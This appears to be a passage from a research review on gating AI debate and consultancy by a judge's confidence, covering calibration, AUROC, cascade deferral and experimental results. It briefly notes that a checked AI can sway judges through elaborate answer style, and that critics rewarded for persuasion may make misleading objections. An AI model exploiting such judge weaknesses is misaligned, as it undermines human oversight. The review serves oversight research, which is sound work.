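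ECE = Σ*ₘ* (|*Bₘ*| / *n*) × |acc(*Bₘ*) − conf(*Bₘ*)|

Here |*Bₘ*| is the number of verdicts in bin *m*, acc is the share of them that are right, and conf is their average confidence. A score of zero means perfect calibration.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict from the judge has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

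Suppose two judges each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. The first reports 70% confidence on every answer. The second reports 99% when it is right and 95% when it is wrong.

| | Always says 70% | Says 99% when right, 95% when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.28 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| What a threshold can do | Send all 100 to debate, or none | Send exactly the 30 wrong answers |

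The first judge is useless for routing, even though it is perfectly calibrated. Routing depends only on which side of the threshold each confidence score falls, so the second judge routes perfectly despite being badly overconfident. Rescaling the scores sends the same cases to debate, as long as the scores stay in the same order and the threshold is moved to match.

Calibration still helps set the threshold. Someone who took the second judge's numbers at face value and set the threshold at 80% would send nothing to debate. They would need some questions with known answers to find out that the threshold should be 97%.

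The Brier score in the table is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. It reflects both calibration and discrimination, and in this example the useless judge gets the better score, so some encouraging results are hard to apply to gates. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports that two leading models had better Brier scores than a human tester on a small private set of multiple-choice questions, and that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. Neither finding shows how well a threshold would separate the models' right answers from their wrong ones.

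Calibration error also depends on how hard the questions are. Radharapu and colleagues compared ways of getting confidence estimates from the same judges. These are the calibration errors for one of those judges, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

| Source of confidence | PPE Correctness | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.131 | 0.145 | 0.045 |
| Agreement across ten samples | 0.208 | 0.243 | 0.052 |
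| Linear probe | 0.025 | 0.077 | 0.067 |

The probe has the lowest error on the first two benchmarks, which are harder, and the highest on RewardBench, where judges are usually right. A judge that nearly always states about 95% confidence will look well calibrated on a benchmark where it is right about 95% of the time. Radharapu and colleagues think this is why stated confidence did so well on RewardBench. They also found that the probe gave high confidence to fewer verdicts, and that those verdicts were more often right. A gate using the probe would probably let fewer errors through and call for debate more often.

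### How well an AI judge's confidence ranks its verdicts

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, give the most detailed measurements of how well a judge's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. JEV is a commercial judge that writes no text. It takes a question and a list of allowed labels and returns a probability for each label. Li and colleagues used the largest probability as JEV's confidence. They were studying when a cheap judge should hand a case to a stronger one, so their experiment did not include debate.

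JEV was tested on three benchmarks. In RewardBench, the judge picks the better of two responses. JudgeBench uses the same task with harder questions in reasoning, mathematics, coding and specialist knowledge. In HaluEval, the judge decides whether supplied evidence supports an answer. The last two rows below, derived from the published counts, show what a threshold of 0.9 would do.

| | RewardBench | JudgeBench | HaluEval |
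|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Verdicts at 0.9 or above | 1,130 of 1,500 | 123 of 350 | 2,491 of 3,000 |
| Wrong verdicts among these | 20 | 7 | 171 |
| Share of all wrong verdicts sent on | 81% | 89% | 55% |
| Share of all right verdicts sent on | about 20% | about 60% | about 11% |

On RewardBench the gate would work as intended, sending on four in five errors but only one in five right verdicts. On JudgeBench it would send on even more of the errors, but only because JEV is rarely confident there. It would also send on well over half of the right verdicts, and a debate might turn some of those wrong.

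HaluEval looks worst for confident errors (wrong verdicts above the threshold), but many of these are probably mistakes in the benchmark. When one of the researchers rechecked a sample of 240 answers without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts, JEV's errors on that sample fell from 30 to 10.

Stronger judges aren't always less prone to confident errors. Li and colleagues also asked other models for a verdict and had them state their label probabilities as numbers. This table gives the share of each judge's errors made with a stated probability of 0.9 or above, when it judged each pair once.

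| Judge | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| JEV | 21% | 12% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 68% |

These shares can mislead because they don't account for how many confident verdicts each judge gave. On JudgeBench, GPT-6's 25% is 6 of its 24 errors, among about 300 confident verdicts. JEV's 12% is 9 of its 75 errors, among only 138 confident verdicts. GPT-6's confidence is the better guide to whether a verdict is right, and its AUROC on single judgments was 0.91, against 0.75 for JEV. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a more serious problem, because it made about 44 errors on JudgeBench and a gate at 0.9 confidence would have let about 30 of them through.

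Averaging Gemini 3.1 Pro's probabilities over both orders of the two responses fixes part of the problem with its confidence. Li and colleagues showed each judge every pair twice, once in each order. A judge that changes its verdict when the order changes is unreliable on that pair, so its confidence should be low. JEV mostly met this standard. It changed 46% of its verdicts when its confidence was below 0.6, and only 3 of 1,293 when it was 0.9 or higher. But over half of Gemini's reversals came at a confidence of 0.9 or higher. Averaging over the two orders raised Gemini's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.91 but made almost no difference for JEV.

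Asking other models is a less promising way to expose confident errors. Li and colleagues cite *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), in which three low-priced language models repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident mistakes.

### Where the ranking fails

JEV's confidence was a poorer guide when the wrong answer was written in a more elaborate style than the right one. Li and colleagues tested this on 500 prompts from RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents the same right and wrong answers in plainer and more elaborate styles. JEV's confidence had an AUROC of 0.84 when both answers had the same style and 0.76 when the wrong answer was more elaborate. Among verdicts with a confidence of 0.9 or above, 7.9% were wrong when the wrong answer was more elaborate, compared with 1.5% when the right answer was. This is a weakness in a judge that checks AI answers, because the AI being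 checked controls the style of its answers.

Confidence no longer ranked right answers above wrong ones when the judges assessed free prose without a source document. They had to say whether each of 200 general responses contained a fabrication. JEV agreed with the human labels 53.5% of the time, GPT-4.1 mini 54.0% and GPT-5.4 56.0%, all close to guessing. Yet their average confidence was 0.91, 0.94 and 0.96 respectively. JEV's AUROC was 0.498, so no confidence threshold would have helped. In Michael and colleagues' study, people judging debates about stories they had not read were also close to guessing beforehand, but their starting credences were near 50%.

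We can't predict from difficulty alone whether a task will be like RewardBench or like this one. JEV's AUROC was only 0.57 on a set of paired answers to prompts with explicit formatting rules, but it ranged from 0.69 to 0.81 on four other sets, covering mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. Li and colleagues conclude that confidence is a good basis for routing when the judge is competent but uncertain, and a poor one when something has misled the judge into being confident.

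### Two reasons for being unsure

A judge can be unsure because it doesn't know the answer, or because informed people disagree about it. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) tries to separate these two causes. The judge there stands in for a pool of experts, and the problem is to choose which items real experts should label.

A judge that gives each of two labels a 50% chance may be sure that the experts are evenly split, or it may be sure that they all agree but not know on which label. Its stated confidence is the same in both cases, although one more expert's opinion would reveal which label the whole pool chose in the second case and add nothing new about the pool in the first.

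The separation uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. An even split between two labels has an entropy of one bit, and certainty has zero. Let *p* be the experts' true distribution of labels, which the judge doesn't know, *m* the average of what it might be, and *y* the next expert's label. Then

H(*m*) = E[H(*p*)] + I(*y*; *p*).

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the expected disagreement among experts. The second is the information that one more label would give about the pool, which measures the judge's ignorance. In the example, the total is one bit in both cases, but it is all disagreement in the first and all ignorance in the second.

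Lail's method estimates the two parts by treating the judge's prediction as equivalent to a certain number of expert labels and adding it to any real labels already collected. A regression on those real labels estimates how many labels each prediction is worth. The method treats ignorance about an item as high when the prediction and the labels together provide little evidence.

Lail first tested whether confidence tracks accuracy on 500 imaginary three-sided dice with known biases. A GPT-5.6 model read a description of each die, predicted how 100 rolls would fall, and stated a confidence from 0 to 100. When the description gave no information about the bias, the model's average confidence was 90.9. When the description gave only a hint that the die was weighted, average confidence dropped to 0.4, though the predictions were about as far off as before. With a detailed description, the predictions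 were almost exact, but average confidence was only 14.8. Perhaps the model was sometimes rating whether an even split was the sensible guess rather than how close that guess would be to the truth. Sending on the tenth of dice with the lowest confidence did no better than sending on a random tenth.

The second test used ChaosNLI, a set of 3,113 sentence pairs, each labeled by 100 people for whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The judge predicted how the labels for each pair would divide. Lail then used each rule to choose a tenth of the pairs to receive an extra expert label, and measured how much the predictions improved.

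| Rule for choosing items | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest estimated ignorance | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Random | 8.3 |
| Highest total uncertainty | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

Stated confidence again did no better than chance. The decomposition did much better, but so did simply picking the items with the fewest labels. The two methods were similar because the regression estimated that nearly every prediction was worth about five labels.

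Lail's results conflict less with those of Li and colleagues than they appear to, because Lail scored predictions of how a group would divide and used one model with one style of prompt. A judge can predict that division badly without getting any verdict wrong. Still, the results show that even a recent model's stated confidence can carry almost no information about its error, so anyone building a gate should check whether confidence tracks error on their own task.

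### Whether recalibration helps, and whether it transfers

A formula fitted to verdicts on questions with known answers can correct an overconfident judge's confidence scores. Temperature scaling, the simplest such formula, divides the log-odds of each confidence by a constant *T*. With *T* = 2, 99% becomes 91% and 95% becomes 81%. Platt scaling also shifts the log-odds up or down by a second constant.

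Neither repair can improve a gate's ranking on a single task, as Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*. AUROC depends only on how verdicts rank by confidence, and a strictly increasing formula preserves that ranking. The judge who said 99% when right and 95% when wrong still routes perfectly after a repair lowers those figures to 91% and 81%. The judge who always said 70% still can't route at all, because its verdicts all still have the same confidence.

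Recalibration can make a confidence threshold match the judge's actual chance of being right, provided the formula suits the task. Afrin and Shihab fitted formulas on one kind of task and applied them to another, testing 1,176 such transfers across 13 judges and eight kinds of task, including mathematics, coding and summarization. In the main group of 448 transfers, which used eight small open models as judges, Platt scaling from another task gave a worse Brier score than the raw confidence numbers 34% of the time. Temperature scaling fitted on just 16 labeled examples from the new task gave a worse score than the raw numbers 9% of the time. Each task had only 40 questions, so the averages are more reliable than the result of any single transfer.

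The raw confidences in that group had an average AUROC of only 0.61. Temperature scaling improved the Brier score considerably but left the AUROC at 0.61, so with or without it, these judges' confidence would have been a poor basis for deciding when to call on debate or consultancy.

Recalibration can make decisions worse if the threshold stays the same. In one test, Afrin and Shihab accepted verdicts with confidence of at least 0.5 and gave a half-point penalty for each verdict withheld. Platt scaling fitted on the other tasks lowered many confidences below 0.5. The share of accepted verdicts fell from 74% to 37%, and the average penalty rose from 0.51 to 0.73.

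JEV shows a similar dependence on the task. In a small pilot, the best-fitting temperatures were 0.65 for RewardBench, 2.15 for JudgeBench and 4.45 for HaluEval, so confidences had to be raised on RewardBench and lowered on the other two. On fresh questions, these corrections helped only on HaluEval.

Differences in calibration between tasks matter more when one gate serves a mixture of them. When its confidence was 0.9 or above, JEV was wrong on 1.8% of RewardBench pairs and 5.7% of JudgeBench pairs, so a single threshold would allow about three times the error rate on JudgeBench, the harder task. Correcting confidence separately for each task could change the ranking across the mixture, because it would move JudgeBench verdicts relative to RewardBench ones. Separate thresholds would have much the same effect.

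### People, before and after a debate

Michael and colleagues published an early measurement of human judges' calibration in 2023, with people as debaters in some sessions and GPT-4 in others. The judges had good reason to be careful, since they competed on a leaderboard that rewarded honest probabilities and learned the right answer after every session. Their final calibration error was 0.11 after debates between people, and 0.16 or 0.17 after consultancy or debates between AIs. In the debates between people, they tended to be underconfident below 90% and overconfident above it. When they were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time. Overconfidence at the top of the scale is a particular problem for a gate that calls on debate or consultancy only when the judge is unsure, because the gate accepts the judge's most confident verdicts without further checking.

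Carro and colleagues found that their human judges' confidence was a useful signal of accuracy. After debate, accuracy was 61.3% overall and 74.0% among judgments with confidence of at least 75. With a threshold of 85, accuracy was 75.0%, but only 27.6% of the judgments qualified.

But both of these results concern confidence after the debate, and a system that calls on debate only when the judge is unsure needs to measure confidence beforehand. Hearing both sides argue and answer each other may be what makes the judge's confidence informative. A system could use post-debate confidence to decide which final verdicts to accept, but not which debates to skip.

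Even after judges have seen the arguments, how likely they are to be right at a given level of confidence depends on the protocol. With consultancy, the human judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73, while their accuracy barely changed. With debate, their confidence rose less, from 58 to 68, and their accuracy improved.

The evidence on human confidence before a debate is thin and inconsistent. Carro and colleagues first asked people about each general topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist, and then about a specific claim. This table compares people who began with a true general belief with those who began with a false one, before hearing any arguments.

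| Experiment | True belief: accuracy, confidence | False belief: accuracy, confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Debate on the same claim | 61.7%, 55 | 20.0%, 61 |
| Debate on a related claim | 73.2%, 58 | 31.3%, 49 |
| Consultancy | 60.4%, 58 | 37.5%, 57 |

Across the three experiments, the two groups differed in accuracy by 23 to 42 points but in average confidence by ten points at most. The less accurate group was slightly more confident in the first experiment, less confident in the second, and about equally confident in the third. Only the second result fits a gate based on confidence, which needs the judge to be less confident when it is less accurate. Confidence may separate right answers from wrong ones better within each group than these averages suggest, but the published results don't include an AUROC for confidence before the debate, which would help test this.

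The pattern was stronger for AI judges that Carro and colleagues had told to hold a true or false belief. Before debate, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 91.4% of the time with the true belief, at an average confidence of 87, and 13.1% of the time with the false one, at an average confidence of 83. Gemini 2.5 Pro with a false belief was right 3.5% of the time, at an average confidence of 94. These models were partly playing a role, so the figures may be a poor guide to mistakes they would make on their own. But debate raised Gemini's accuracy with the false belief to 20.2%, and a rule that called for debate only when confidence was below 80 would probably have skipped most of those debates.

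## Why an unsure judge is not always a judge who can be helped

Even if a judge's confidence perfectly ranked its verdicts by how likely they are to be correct, it could still be a poor guide to when to call a debate, because low confidence doesn't indicate whether a debate would fix a wrong verdict. The debaters may not know the answer either, or they may know it but be unable to convey it to this judge. Calling them in then wastes money and may turn some correct verdicts into wrong ones.

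### The best rule for asking for help

For a question *x*, let *p*(*x*) be the chance that the judge is right alone, and *q*(*x*) the chance that the same judge is right after the protocol. The best rule is to run the protocol when

*q*(*x*) − *p*(*x*) > cost.

The cost of running the protocol is measured here in units of accuracy. If a developer would run a debate only if it raised the chance of a right verdict by at least two percentage points, the cost is 0.02.

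Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, proved a rule of this form for cascades, in which a model that uses little compute answers first and a gate decides whether to pass the question to one that uses more. Their experiments used image classifiers, with no judge or debate. They also showed that a wrong decision loses the difference between *q* − *p* and the cost, so a gate can misjudge many questions where the two are close without losing much.

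A confidence gate uses only an estimate of *p*. It does as well as the best rule if ranking questions from lowest to highest *p* also ranks them from most to least gain. The simplest case is an expensive model that is equally accurate on every question, because the gain then depends only on *p*.

Debate can meet a looser condition. Suppose it repairs a share *r* of the judge's wrong verdicts and damages a share *d* of the right ones, and that these shares are the same at every level of confidence. Then

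*q* − *p* = (1 − *p*)*r* − *pd* = *r* − *p*(*r* + *d*).

The gain falls steadily as *p* rises, so ranking questions by confidence again puts them in the right order. Even if debate took no time or compute, it would stop being worthwhile once *p* reached *r*/(*r* + *d*). The counts from the experiment by Carro and colleagues put that point at about 63% for Claude Sonnet 4, 77% for the human judges and 97% for GPT-5.2, although the same model argued in front of all of them. A threshold of 80% would therefore send too many of Sonnet's questions to debate and too few of GPT-5.2's. These figures are rough, since some rest on only a handful of spoiled answers. They also depend on *r* and *d* being the same for confident and unconfident verdicts, which may well be false.

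### How confidence can pick the wrong questions

Jitkrittum and colleagues found three situations in which a confidence gate did clearly worse than it could have.

In one experiment, the helper was a large classifier trained on all the dog pictures in a standard collection but only a few percent of the other pictures. A small general classifier was sometimes unsure about pictures of other things, and the gate passed these to the dog specialist, which was even worse at classifying them. The equivalent in debate would be a pair of debaters who are expert in mathematics but poor at law, with a gate that calls them whenever the judge is unsure about a legal question.

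Noisy labels also make the gate less useful. The researchers scrambled the training labels for 10 or 25 of the 100 classes, which left both classifiers close to guessing on those classes. The small classifier had low confidence there, so the gate used its budget on pictures that neither classifier could get right. Similarly, a judge may be unsure because the experts disagree, in which case a debate can't reveal a consensus.

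The remaining situation is a shift in the data, where some classes had 500 training pictures and others only 50, while the test set had equal numbers of each. The larger network did better on the rare classes, but the small network's confidence was a poor guide to how much it would gain from help on them. In the versions of these experiments without a specialist, noise or a shift, confidence did about as well as any other method tested.

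A gate based on the judge's confidence can send the wrong questions to debate. Suppose a judge faces 500 questions of type A and 500 of type B. Type A questions depend on obscure facts that the debaters don't know either, so the judge is right 60% of the time with or without debate. Type B questions are calculations in which the judge sometimes makes a slip that a debater can point out, so debate raises accuracy from 80% to 95%. The judge is calibrated and states 60% confidence on type A and 80% on type B. If the gate calls for debate whenever confidence is below 70%, it sends every type A question to debate and no type B questions.

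| Policy | Debates | Type A right | Type B right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 0 | 300 | 400 | 700 |
| Gate at 70% confidence | 500 | 300 | 400 | 700 |
| Debate on a random half | 500 | 300 | about 438 | about 738 |
| Debate on type B only | 500 | 300 | 475 | 775 |
| Debate on everything | 1,000 | 300 | 475 | 775 |

The gate sends every type A question to debate and no type B questions, so it runs 500 debates and gains nothing. Choosing questions at random would have worked better. This happens even though the judge's confidence is perfectly calibrated and tends to be higher on right answers. Raising the threshold above 80% would achieve the whole gain, but only by debating every question.

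### When the helper is the same judge

Applying the cascade rule to debate takes some extra assumptions, because the second model in a gated debate is the same judge after hearing arguments, not a separate system as in a cascade.

A second model gives the same answer whether or not the first has been asked, but a judge who has already stated a verdict may be reluctant to change it. *q* therefore has to describe a judge who answered first and then heard the debate. Debates on the same question also vary from run to run, so *q* is an average over the arguments these particular debaters might produce, and it can change whenever a developer retrains or replaces them.

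The judge's weaknesses also affect both *p* and *q*. A judge who struggles with statistics will probably be unsure when answering a statistical question alone, and may still get it wrong after a good explanation. So *p* and *q* may be more closely correlated than they would be for two unrelated models.

This matters because of a formula that Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derived for cascades of language models. It compares a gate that sends the least confident questions for help with one that sends the same number at random. Let *a* be accuracy alone and *b* accuracy after help. Averaged over every possible number of questions sent, the confidence gate's advantage is

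*a*(1 − *a*)(AUROC before − ½) − *b*(1 − *b*)(AUROC after − ½).

Both AUROCs use the judge's initial confidence. "AUROC before" measures how well that confidence ranks the unaided verdicts, and "AUROC after" measures how well it ranks the verdicts that follow the help. If it ranks both equally well, and accuracy hasn't changed much, the two terms nearly cancel.

In the A and B example, the judge's initial confidence has an AUROC of 0.62 for its own verdicts and 0.75 for the verdicts it would give after debate. The formula gives −0.019, so on average the gate does about two percentage points worse than random selection.

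Bouchard tested the effect with simulated confidence scores, all of which predicted whether the first model was right with an AUROC of 0.9. Some scores tracked only whether that model was right, while others also tracked how hard the question was for seven other models. The table shows the average advantage over random selection in percentage points. The second column is for scores with as much shared difficulty as the simulation allowed.

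| Benchmark | Own correctness only | With shared difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 5.7 | 2.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 3.9 | −1.1 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.2 | −1.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 5.3 | −0.1 |

Someone building a gate who measured only the usual AUROC would see 0.9 in every cell and miss the difference. Real confidence scores seem to lie between the extremes. With real scores, two-model cascades beat the best single model at the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points.

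In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) asked a small model each of 250 school mathematics problems ten times and measured how much its answers varied. This variation predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.871, but it predicted which of those errors a model twelve times larger would fix with an AUROC of only 0.734. On a second set of 150 problems, the AUROC for predicting fixes was 0.648.

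Disagreement was still a useful signal. Sending the 56% of problems with the most disagreement to the larger model gave 52.8% accuracy, compared with 43.5% for sending a random 56% and 48.4% for sending every problem. Sending only some problems was more accurate than sending them all because it left the small model some problems that only it got right.

Pishehvar and colleagues argue that escalation should help most on questions of medium difficulty, because the small model doesn't need help on easy questions and both models fail on the hardest. They couldn't show this directly because their measure of difficulty was too weak to predict the benefit. But they did see the extreme case on PopQA, a set of factual questions about people and things of varying fame. Neither model knew enough of the answers, so the researchers stopped testing signals on it.

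### Where debate repaired errors in two small models

*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) comes closer to the question of when to call a debate, though it tests multi-agent debate rather than debate before a judge. Two instances of the same model critique each other's answers over three rounds, and then that model acts as moderator and gives a final answer.

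The experiment used Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B, two open models with about 8 billion parameters each. Each model answered 300 questions that require combining several facts from supplied passages, and 150 school mathematics problems. It answered them using three procedures: a single answer, a vote among three sampled answers, and a debate. Each procedure had a limit of 960 generated tokens per question. The oracle in the table chooses among all three procedures.

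| Task and model | Single answer | Vote of three | Debate | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions, Llama | 39.7% | 40.3% | 43.7% | 57.7% |
| Multi-step questions, Ministral | 48.3% | 49.0% | 47.0% | 62.7% |
| Mathematics, Llama | 81.3% | 83.3% | 60.7% | 90.7% |
| Mathematics, Ministral | 90.7% | 74.7% | 79.3% | 95.3% |

On the multi-step questions, the oracle beat the best single procedure by about 14 percentage points for both models. Part of that gain is probably luck that no gate could predict, because an oracle choosing between two runs of the same vote would also beat either run.

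Hu and colleagues tried a gate on these questions that called a debate only when all three sampled answers differed. It raised Llama's accuracy to 45.0%, 1.3 points higher than debating every question, while sending only a quarter of them to debate. Ministral reached 50.7%, 1.7 points higher than always voting. Neither gain was statistically significant, with confidence intervals from about −4 to +5 points for Llama and −2 to +4 for Ministral. The pooled gain across both models, 1.6 points, wasn't significant either.

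The published results can also be used to count how many wrong answers the debate corrected, and how many right answers it made wrong, at each level of agreement among the three samples.

| Model and samples | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, all three agree | 17 of 61 (28%) | 18 of 66 (27%) | −1 |
| Llama, two agree | 14 of 56 (25%) | 17 of 43 (40%) | −3 |
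| Llama, all differ | 16 of 62 (26%) | 2 of 12 (17%) | +14 |
| Ministral, all three agree | 5 of 26 (19%) | 8 of 72 (11%) | −3 |
| Ministral, two agree | 8 of 52 (15%) | 16 of 57 (28%) | −8 |
| Ministral, all differ | 14 of 75 (19%) | 9 of 18 (50%) | +5 |

Debate corrected about a quarter of Llama's wrong answers and a little under a fifth of Ministral's, regardless of how much the samples agreed. Disagreement among the samples predicted which answers were wrong, but not which of those debate could correct.

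Hu and colleagues conclude that disagreement predicts where debate is safe rather than where it is useful. On Llama, debate's hurt rate fell from 14% when all three samples agreed to 2.7% when all three differed. But most of that drop occurred because only 12 of the 74 answers in the second group were right to begin with. Ministral's hurt rate when all three samples differed was 9.7%, and debate spoiled half of its 18 right answers. If anything, debate was more likely to spoil those right answers than the others.

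The gate also missed most of the wrong answers that debate could correct for Llama. Of the 47 that debate corrected, 31 (66%) were on questions where at least two samples agreed, so the gate did not call for debate. The paper's abstract describes all 31 as unanimous, but the paper's counts show that only 17 were, or 36% of the 47. No rule based only on disagreement among the samples could have separated those 17 from the 18 unanimous correct answers that debate made wrong.

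Hu and colleagues tried to find the unanimous errors by asking Llama to give one reason its answer might be wrong, and then to keep or change the answer. Llama changed all 127 unanimous answers, including the 66 right ones, so this question was useless for routing. Llama may have changed its answers in response to any challenge, or the wording of the prompt may have pushed it toward changing them.

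### Evidence from human judges and from choosing among responses

For debate in front of a judge, the most direct test is still Carro and colleagues' comparison of less and more confident people. The less confident group gained 3.8 to 4.6 percentage points more than the other group, depending on whether the groups were split at the median, at 50 or at 70. None of these differences was statistically significant, and all three splits divide the same people, so they amount to one weak result rather than three.

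Even if the difference is real, it doesn't justify skipping debates for the confident group. With an average gain of about 10 points and groups of equal size, a difference of about 4 points would mean gains of roughly 12 points for the unsure group and 8 for the confident group. Letting the confident judges decide alone would give up those 8 points. For these judges, a gate might save money, but debating everything would be more accurate.

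Part of the difficulty may be how the judge expresses uncertainty. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, studied a judge that scores four responses to the same prompt so that a system can pick the best one. The gate could consult a trusted reference score on a quarter of the prompts. This score is far more reliable help than a debate, so the only problem was finding the prompts where it would matter.

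On 500 prompts, one gate called for help when the margin between the judge's two highest scores was small. This captured 5% of the gain available over choosing prompts at random. The judge used so few distinct scores that its top two were tied 99% of the time, so the margin hardly distinguished one prompt from another. Another gate used a range that the judge gave for each score, which should contain the true score 95% of the time, and called for help when the range was wide. This captured 26% of the available gain.

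The ranges were too narrow, containing the reference score only 74% of the time, but their relative widths were still informative. Width correlated only slightly with whether the judge had picked the wrong response (0.08), but more strongly with how much better the best response was when the judge had done so (0.34). A gate that is bad at predicting errors can therefore still be of some use if it predicts how valuable help would be. In debate, the equivalent would be predicting how likely the debaters are to correct an error.

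### Training a gate to predict the benefit

A developer can train a gate to predict that benefit directly. Jitkrittum and colleagues ran both models on examples with known answers. They recorded +1 if the second model fixed an error, −1 if it introduced one and 0 if nothing changed. They then trained a small network to predict this number from the first model's output, so the gate could decide without running the second model.

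Such a gate, trained on enough A and B questions, would learn to call for debate when the judge's confidence is 80% but not when it is 60%. It could learn this from confidence alone, because in that example confidence happens to identify the type of question. Trained gates beat plain confidence in all three situations where confidence did poorly.

Trained gates can also learn patterns that don't generalize. When the dog specialist's training set included 8% of the other pictures, the specialist's advantage became harder to predict, and the gate fitted its training examples well but did badly on new ones. Hu and colleagues had similar trouble with 300 questions and four features, including question length and the samples' disagreement. One trained gate scored 3.4 points below the best fixed procedure on Llama and did not beat it on Ministral.

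Bouchard had more success with language models, using a numerical summary of each prompt and response. Gates trained to predict the benefit of escalation beat similar gates trained to predict the first model's correctness on four of five benchmarks. Training on benefit raised the cascade's gain over the best single model from 5.3 to 7.2 points on TriviaQA and from 4.7 to 7.3 on LiveCodeBench. On MMLU there was no real difference. When the gates were given only token probabilities, the choice of training target changed the results by at most 0.6 points.

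To train a gate for debate, the judge would have to answer every training question twice, once before the debate and once after. The gate would learn to predict how much one protocol helps one judge, so its designers would need to decide which protocol to use.

### Which protocol to call

Elasky and colleagues' comparison of debate with open consultancy suggests that whether an unsure judge can be helped depends mainly on the models involved. In their debates, the same model played both proposer and critic, and a weaker model judged whether the proposed solution was right.

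The score is macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. The last two columns show how often judges who reached a correct verdict had checked the solution themselves. Each range covers a short and a full version of the protocol.

| Stronger model and judge | Gain from debate over consultancy (points) | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
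|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, code | 14.0 | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, logic | 14.0 | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, logic | 15.7 | 98–100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, code | 1.4 (not significant) | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | −0.2 (not significant) | 61–67% | 25–53% |

The pairings in which the critic helped differed from the others in how much better the critic was than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Every critic, including the two that didn't help, was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that gap didn't distinguish the pairings.

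Debate's gain over consultancy depends partly on the wording of the judge's prompt. A simpler prompt cut the gain for the larger Qwen pairing from 14.0 to 7.3 points, mostly because consultancy improved. Extra computing power doesn't explain the rest, since adding a second independent consultant did not close the gap to debate on the programming problems.

These are gains over consultancy, but a gate is useful only if the help improves on the judge alone. It probably did, since in the three successful pairings the judge's score with a critic came within three points of the critic's own score, which was higher than the unaided judge's. A judge that simply deferred to its critic would also score that close to the critic. The high rates of checking are evidence against simple deference, though the critics had no incentive to mislead the judge. A critic with an incentive to get a wrong solution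 accepted would be a harder test.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the successful pairings, the verdicts with and without the later exchanges agreed on 94% to 99% of cases. The gate could therefore request one critique instead of a full debate. This would lower the penalty for asking for help in the gate's rule, so it could call on the critic more often.

In their 2026 experiment on training with debate, Kenton and colleagues found instead that letting the solver reply to the critic helped more when the judge was weaker. With a single critique, the critic easily swayed the weakened judge. When the solver could also reply, the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the standard judge was with a critique alone. The difference may come from the training. Kenton and colleagues rewarded their critic for persuading the judge, which gives it a reason to make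 misleading objections that a reply can expose. Elasky and colleagues used existing models without further training.

The best protocol may also depend on the judge. Jiang and colleagues tested a collaborative procedure in which the arguing models can concede points. It did 6.3% better than debate with the weakest judge, but 3.7% and 2.8% worse with two stronger ones. They suggest that weak judges find it easier to check an agreed chain of reasoning than to decide between two skilled opponents. The comparison across judges used only one pair of arguing models, so it is suggestive at best.

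### Choosing by workload instead of by case

Elasky and colleagues propose checking whether debate is likely to help before using it. A developer would take a sample of the intended work with known answers, and have the judge and the critic each assess the proposed solutions alone. If the critic isn't clearly better, the judge has little to gain. If it is, the developer runs the judge with the critic's opinion and reads some transcripts to see whether the judge still checks the solutions for itself.

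This test can replace the case-by-case decision or come before it. Suppose the type A questions in the earlier example all come from a history archive and the type B questions from an accounting department. Testing the two sources separately would show that debate helps only with the accounting questions. The developer could then turn debate off for history and on for accounting, and get the full gain of 75 right answers without using the judge's confidence. If both types came mixed from the same source, the test would show only debate's average effect, which would favor debating every question.

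The test also has less evidence behind it than the table's neat division suggests. Elasky and colleagues found the condition by studying the five pairings it explains, so it has yet to predict a new result. The judge and the critic came from the same company in every pairing, and may share blind spots that another company's model would not have. A developer would also have to repeat the test whenever the judge, the critic or the work changed.

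The developer could also measure the benefit of debate at different levels of confidence within each kind of work. This would involve recording the judge's verdicts before and after debate on questions with known answers, grouping them by starting confidence, and calling debates only in the groups where accuracy rises enough to justify the debate. This method estimates *q* − *p* directly and would identify cases like A and B, where debate should be used for the more confident group.

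The main obstacle is the number of questions needed. If debate changes whether the verdict is right in 20% of cases, and the net gain in one group is five percentage points, an experiment needs about 600 questions with known answers from that group to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. The groups in the experiment by Hu and colleagues had between 74 and 127 questions.

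## Systems that start a debate only when confidence is low

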